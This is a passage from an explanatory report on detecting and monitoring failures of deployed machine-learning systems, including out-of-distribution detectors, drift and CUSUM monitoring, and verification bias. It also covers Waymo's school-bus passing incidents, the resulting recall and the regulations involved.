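Li, Lu and colleagues raise a more basic objection: most of these detectors don't measure unfamiliarity either. Highest class probability and energy measure how sure the classifier is of its label, and distance measures whether its internal numbers are unusual. Neither always shows whether the input is new. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. It had learned nothing that separates dogs from cats, so the distance score had an AUROC of only 0.54. In another, they used photographs from the same collection as the classifier's training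 data that contained several objects. The photographs were familiar but the right label was unclear, and scores based on confidence often failed to distinguish them from new kinds of image.

Li, Lu and colleagues also examined the usual remedies:

- **Larger models** help slowly. They trained a separate program on both familiar and unfamiliar images, to find the best result that any detector could get from a model's internal numbers. Even with the largest model, it fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard test.
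- **Training a classifier to be unsure about strange images** improved detection on most tests, but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
- **An extra class for unknown things** works if the unknown things resemble the training examples. A classifier of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its "unknown" examples, recognised bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice.
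- **Comparing several models** shows how much they disagree about the label. With enough training data they will agree, even on something none of them has seen.

The best recent detectors avoid part of the problem by not relying only on a classifier's own training. Kahya and colleagues' detector uses a model trained on many kinds of tissue and their descriptions, so it is more likely to represent what makes a rare tumour different. Li, Lu and colleagues accept that broad training usually helps. Ilyas and colleagues trained the extra class in their street detector on artificial obstacles, and it also found real ones. Its weaker results on RoadAnomaly fit the objection, though, since those images were less like its training scenes.

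Some unfamiliar inputs always lead to an error. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes photographs of the outside of the eye, and even chest X-rays, that are accidentally fed to programs meant for images of the retina. Such a program cannot give a correct answer about a chest X-ray, so unfamiliarity is the right thing to measure. A simple check may be enough, because retinal images are so alike.

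The case for flagging unfamiliar inputs is weaker when the change is mild, such as a new scanner. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that developers should often make the model work on such images instead of flagging them. They are right that a model that works on these images is better than a flag. But nobody knows whether the model works on images from the new scanner until somebody tests it, and a flag can prompt that test. Developers should therefore report how many of the model's errors a detector catches, as well as how many unfamiliar inputs it catches.

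### What to do after a flag

A flag has no effect until something acts on it. Whether an action is worthwhile depends on how often the flags are right. If p is the chance that a flag is real, acting reduces harm on average when:

p × (harm prevented if the flag is real) > (1 − p) × (harm caused if it is false)

In the example where 0.2% of alarms were real, there were about 526 false alarms for each true one. An emergency stop would make sense only if it prevented at least 526 times as much harm in a real alarm as it caused in a false one. Easing off the accelerator causes so little harm that it might be justified when hard braking would not be.

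In medicine, the program usually **abstains** on a flagged image, giving no answer and leaving a person to read it. This reduces errors only if the program would have misread more of the flagged images than the person does. Suppose a program misreads 100 of 1,000 scans, a detector flags 100 scans, and a radiologist misreads five of those. If the flagged scans include 40 of the program's errors, total errors fall from 100 to 65. If they include only three, because most of the flagged scans came from a new scanner that the program handles well, total errors rise to 102.

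Abstaining also takes staff time, and it may delay results more for some patients than for others. If children are rare in the training data, the detector may flag most of their scans, and they will wait longer for a result. Letting the model assess those scans anyway could be worse for them, but a hospital should compare flag rates between groups just as it compares miss rates.

A driving system can't decline to give an output, because the car is still moving. It can **hand over** control to a person in the driver's seat, who may need several seconds to look up and understand the scene. At 45 mph, a car travels about 100 metres in five seconds. The Uber operator in Tempe looked up only about a second before the crash. If false alarms were frequent, drivers would also learn to ignore the request. A driverless car can request help from remote staff instead, but they may have only the car's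 camera images, where smoke also hides the road. A large fire or a storm could also cause many cars to request help at once.

**Slowing down** gives the software more time and is often the best first response. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter, from 29 metres to 7 for a car that starts at 45 mph and brakes firmly. The risk is that a driver behind doesn't expect it, especially on a freeway. Slowing may also not be enough, for example if the car is heading into deep water.

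Stopping prevents the car from driving into whatever lies ahead, but a car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops near a fire may block a fire engine or leave its passengers in the smoke. On a flooded road, the car has to stop before it reaches the water, so the system must flag the scene early enough for the car to brake. The car then needs a way to turn round, or someone to move it if the water is rising.

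## Finding failures after deployment

An anomaly detector checks inputs one at a time, but some failures appear only as a trend over weeks or months. A hospital may replace its scanners, a disease may become more common, or an update may change how a fleet of cars drives. People can watch for such changes in a model's inputs, its outputs, and its error rate once the true outcomes are known.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

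Inputs are the quickest to check because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. One common measure, the population stability index, compares each category's share of cases at launch (e) with its share now (a):

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

If portable X-rays rise from 20% to 40% of a hospital's images, the population stability index is 0.20, with 0.14 from portable images and 0.06 from the others. Analysts often treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large shift, but these limits are only conventions. If the model misreads 30% of portable X-rays and 5% of the others, its overall error rate rises from 10% to 15%, although it has become no worse on either kind. If it reads both kinds equally well, the same shift leaves its overall error rate unchanged.

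A hospital can calculate this index only for traits it records, but it could track hidden subgroups with the clustering method that Bissoto and colleagues tested. A chest X-ray classifier was about 90% accurate in most of the groups the method found and below 60% in a few. If one of the groups with low accuracy started to grow, the hospital would know which patients to check first, but it would still need their diagnoses to find out whether the model was failing.

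A model's outputs are just as easy to monitor but can mislead. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and a model finds 80% of them and correctly clears 90% of everyone else. It flags 13.5% of all patients. Then the disease becomes twice as common, and a new scanner cuts the share of cases the model finds to 40%. The model now flags 13% of patients, but the cases it misses have risen from 1% of all patients to 6%. A steady share of flagged patients is therefore poor evidence that a model still works, though a sudden change deserves investigation.

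Error rates directly measure how often a deployed system fails, but they are known only after a delay. A missed fracture may come to light within days, while a missed cancer may take a year or more.

### A chart that adds up misses

Once outcomes are known, someone has to decide how many misses should trigger an investigation. Suppose a hospital confirms 20 ill patients a month and its model has always had a 10% chance of missing each one. If staff investigate every month with four or more misses, chance alone will trigger an investigation about one month in eight.

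A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward from one patient to the next. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. A hospital could set one up for misses like this:

1. Choose an acceptable miss rate and a rate that would require action, here 10% and 20%.
2. Give each result a weight based on how much more likely it is at the higher rate. A miss gets ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.69, and a correct detection gets ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.12. Rescaled and rounded, these are +6 and −1.
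3. Start at zero and add the weight for each ill patient in turn. If the total would fall below zero, set it to zero, so that a long run of good results can't hide a later decline.
4. Investigate when the total reaches a limit, here 30.

In this invented run, the alarm comes at the eleventh patient:

| Ill patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
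| Missed? | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Total | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 15 | 21 | 20 | 26 | 32 |

A higher limit means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. With a limit of 30 and a steady miss rate of 10%, a false alarm occurs about once every 920 ill patients, or once in nearly four years at this hospital. If the miss rate doubles to 20%, the alarm sounds after about 60 ill patients, or three months. The model misses about 12 patients in that time, six more than it would have missed at the old rate.

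Detecting a failure that affects only one subgroup takes much longer. If the subgroup makes up 10% of ill patients, the hospital sees only two ill patients from it a month, and a separate chart for them would need about two and a half years to detect the same doubling of the miss rate. The chart for all patients would hardly change, because the overall miss rate would rise only from 10% to 11%. Fifteen similar hospitals could detect the change in about two months by pooling their results, provided that the model had failed at all of them.

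### Missed patients who stay invisible

A chart of missed cases is reliable only if the hospital learns about the misses. Suppose a model screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. It flags 60 people with the disease and 90 without it, and everyone it flags gets a CT scan. The other 850 go home without a scan, including 40 who have the disease. If two of those 40 return with symptoms and are scanned, the hospital's records will show 60 cases found and two missed. The recorded sensitivity will be 97%, but the true figure is 60%. Statisticians call this verification bias, and it comes from how the model's performance is measured rather than from the model itself.

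It can also reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 ill patients, and the model misses 20 in A and 40 in B. Half of the missed patients in A return to the same hospital and get the right test, but only a tenth of those in B do, perhaps because they have worse insurance or live further away. The recorded miss rate is then 11% in A (10 of 90) and 6% in B (4 of 64), so the hospital would conclude that the model works better for B.

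The most reliable remedy is to test a random sample of the people the model cleared. If the hospital scans 85 of the 850 and finds four who are ill, it can estimate that the model missed about 40 and that its sensitivity is about 60%. With only four cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 37% to 85%, so the hospital would need a larger sample to detect a modest decline. Scans also cost money and expose healthy people to radiation. Asking a second radiologist to read a sample of the original images is cheaper, but it won't find disease that the images don't show.

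Good care can distort the record in the other direction. If a model correctly warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and staff prevent it, the hospital may record a false alarm. As staff prevent more of these deteriorations, the model appears to become less accurate.

Car companies have a similar problem, because a dangerous manoeuvre that hurts nobody may leave no record outside the company. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses provided an outside record.

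### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove round the front of it and along its other side while students were getting off. A local television station, WXIA, aired a video of this, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

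NHTSA, the road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October because of the media coverage. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

The Austin school district had evidence of many more illegal passes by Waymo's cars. It had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who passed them illegally, as School Transportation News reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district told Waymo on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that the cars had made 19 illegal passes since the school year began. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

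Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. Some of the five may not show that the update failed, because Waymo installed it gradually until 17 November and some cars may still have had the old software. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours buses were running. Atlanta's district made a similar request, according to Education Week (2026). Waymo announced a recall in early December but declined to suspend service, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

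Waymo's recall, filed with NHTSA on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo traced the problem to two pieces of software that had worked acceptably on their own. One was an existing feature that kept its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. The other was a new method of predicting what other road users would do, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new method, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and made the car drive on. The November update gave priority to staying stopped for the bus.

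The safety researcher Phil Koopman disputes this explanation in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He points out that many of the cars on video never visibly stopped or slowed, while Waymo described cars that were stopping or had stopped and then set off again. There may also have been another cause, since Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and the district recorded 19 passes, though police may not have issued a citation for every pass.

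An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 is stronger evidence that the recall addressed only part of the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus facing it across the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The car sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the stop, and nobody crashed.

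The December recall concerned software that treated a waiting car as an obstacle to the bus. In January, the software apparently couldn't tell whether the bus's signals were on, and the person who was supposed to decide got it wrong. Correcting the fault behind the recall would not have prevented the January pass.

In February, Waymo told a US senator that its software could reject remote advice, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The senator's office asks whether a slow connection gave the worker outdated information. A slow connection seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Waymo's average delay for US staff was 150 milliseconds each way, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved.

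By mid-January the Austin district had counted 24 illegal passes. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

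The incidents after the remedy show that illegal passes continued, but the update may still have made them less frequent. Waymo's first known incident came only eight weeks before the update was complete, and the query came almost a year after the update. For example, if there had been 20 passes in those eight weeks and 30 in the next 30 school weeks, most would have come after the remedy even though the weekly rate had fallen by 60%.

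### Who noticed, and what testing missed

Waymo did find some of the evidence itself, but outsiders supplied much of it:

| Failure | Who detected it |
|---|---|
| Pass in Atlanta | a television station aired the video |
| First event in Waymo's recall filing | Waymo's monitoring of its cars |
| Conflict between the two pieces of software | Waymo's engineers, in October |
| Passes in Austin before and after the update | the school district, with its bus cameras |
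| Remote worker's wrong answer | bus cameras recorded the pass, and the NTSB published the exchange |
| Most known incidents came after the remedy | NHTSA |

The first event in the recall filing also took place on 22 September. Waymo did not name the city, so this may or may not be the Atlanta incident. Its engineers found the cause while investigating an increase in its cars illegally passing buses, so the company was evidently tracking how often this happened. It had approved a fix by 30 October but did not decide on a recall until 2 December. Eight days earlier, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) had asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo had a fix and planned to file a recall for it.

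Waymo's chief safety officer, Peña (2026), told the Senate in *Written Testimony* that the company uses 12 methods to judge whether its system is ready and issues no software update without a formal review. Peña also said that an outside auditor had confirmed that Waymo's safety case, its structured argument that the system is safe enough, followed industry standards. If Waymo used the same process the previous August, the release that caused the problem passed it. The November update had also passed validation.

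The first failure was hard to catch by testing parts separately, because the feature for avoiding buses' paths had caused no known trouble until the prediction software changed. A better check would run every new release through a large set of simulated bus stops and reject it if the car moves before the stop arm goes in. The set would need long stops, buses at different angles and various patterns of lights. To cover the January failure, testers would also have to give the software wrong answers from remote staff.

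A physical test can easily leave out the conditions that matter, as one in Austin shows. In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a school district parking lot and tested them for four hours with seven buses. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. The parking lot probably had none of the passing traffic that surrounded the car on 12 January.

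Koopman argues that Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from its operational design domain as soon as it knew that its cars were mishandling them. In a statement about the violations to an Austin television station, Waymo said that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. That comparison is relevant to the district's request, which would have kept the cars off the road for about eight hours each school day and sent some passengers back to human drivers, who illegally pass Austin's school buses about 7,000 times a year. But it's a weak reason to reject a narrower restriction. Koopman notes that districts publish the places and times of their bus stops, so Waymo could have routed cars around many of them until it had evidence that the fault was fixed.

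### How many safe encounters prove a repair?

Suppose every encounter with a stopped bus carries the same chance p of an illegal pass, independent of the others. The chance of n encounters in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a run, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A run of 300 encounters without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate before the repair was one in 200, the unrepaired software would still complete 300 encounters without a failure 22% of the time. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

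Waymo's cars encounter enough school buses to set a much lower bound than 300 encounters allow. The company said in January that its cars handled thousands of these encounters every week, as quoted in Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). At 3,000 a week, ten weeks without a failure would lower the bound on the failure rate to 0.01%. At that rate, the fleet would still pass a stopped bus illegally about once every three weeks.

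The formula also works only if someone notices every failure. If checks catch only half of the illegal passes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2% even after 300 encounters with none detected. Koopman suspects that many passes go unnoticed in districts whose buses have no cameras. Waymo could reduce this problem by having a second program or a person check its cars' recordings for buses that the driving software failed to recognise.

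Independence is harder to achieve. Suppose the two cars in the parking lot had passed the seven buses 300 times without a mistake, about 43 times per bus. Repeated passes of the same bus give similar results, so they provide less evidence than the same number of different buses. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent encounters from the size of each cluster, m, and the correlation within it, ρ:

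n_effective = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 passes provide only as much evidence as about 14 independent encounters, and the bound rises from 1% to about 20%. Encounters on the road can be correlated too, for example if a car meets the same bus on the same street every morning.

Waymo told Reuters in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. If that account is complete, it is good evidence of improvement in Austin. The district's count of illegal passes rose from 19 to 24 between 20 November and mid-January, or roughly one per school week. At that rate, the chance of ten school weeks without one would be about 1 in 22,000. But a lack of citations is weaker evidence about cities without bus cameras, and it can't rule out a rare fault that appears only with an unusual bus or street. It also matters which software the cars were running, since each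 later update could bring the problem back.

Supporting Waymo's claim that it outperforms human drivers around school buses requires counting how often both encounter stopped buses. Koopman compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin with about 7,000 violations in an area of 700,000 residents, or 12 per 100 cars against one per 100 people. These rates are not directly comparable because a robotaxi drives for far more of the day than a private car and so meets more buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus.

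### What the rules require

Several sets of rules cover failures in use, but few require a company to measure them by subgroup:

| Rule | Binding? | Subgroup results |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device reporting | yes | not required |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices, January 2025 | no | recommended |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | from December 2027 or August 2028 | required in technical documentation |
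| US crash-reporting order for automated driving | yes | not required |
| US vehicle recall law | yes | not required |
| ISO 21448 | voluntary standard | not required |

In the US, a medical device manufacturer that learns its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury must tell the FDA, normally within 30 days. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. These duties depend on somebody connecting the harm to the device. If a program finds no cancer in a patient and another hospital finds it a year later, the manufacturer may never hear about it.

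The FDA's draft guidance would encourage developers to look for such problems earlier. It recommends that they report performance by traits such as age, sex and race when they apply to sell a device, and plan how to monitor it afterwards. Companies can choose another approach that satisfies the law, although the FDA can make monitoring a binding condition for a particular device. Without such a condition, a developer could follow the reporting rules and still not know that its model had become worse for one group. Only a small share of studies have published subgroup results, so a recommendation alone may not change much.

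The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. They must also examine their data for biases that could affect health or safety. Their technical documentation must give the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom they intend it to be used. The article on monitoring does not mention subgroups, so the Act is less clear about whether providers must repeat this measurement every year.

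An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. EU law already requires device manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The AI Act's high-risk duties largely do not apply to cars because the EU regulates cars through vehicle approval.

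**US crash reports and recalls.** NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving systems. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The illegal passes in Austin involved no collision, so the order did not require reports of them. It also does not require companies to report how often their cars handled the same situation safely, which regulators would need to know to calculate a failure rate.

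A manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a free remedy, even if no crash has occurred. Waymo therefore had to file a recall for software it had already replaced. The law sets no minimum number of safe encounters to show that a remedy works, so NHTSA has to judge the evidence case by case, as it is doing in the school-bus query.

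**ISO 21448** is an international standard for road vehicles that covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The sensors and software work as designed, but the design can't cope with the situation or with foreseeable misuse. Uber's software in Tempe had this kind of flaw because it discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. So did Waymo's software when it moved cars out of the way of stationary buses.

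The standard divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers should reduce the risk from known hazards to an acceptable level, search for unknown hazards, and keep monitoring vehicles in use because testing will not find every hazard. Developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A company could therefore follow the standard without comparing how well its cars detect children and adults, unless it had already identified children as a group its system might miss.
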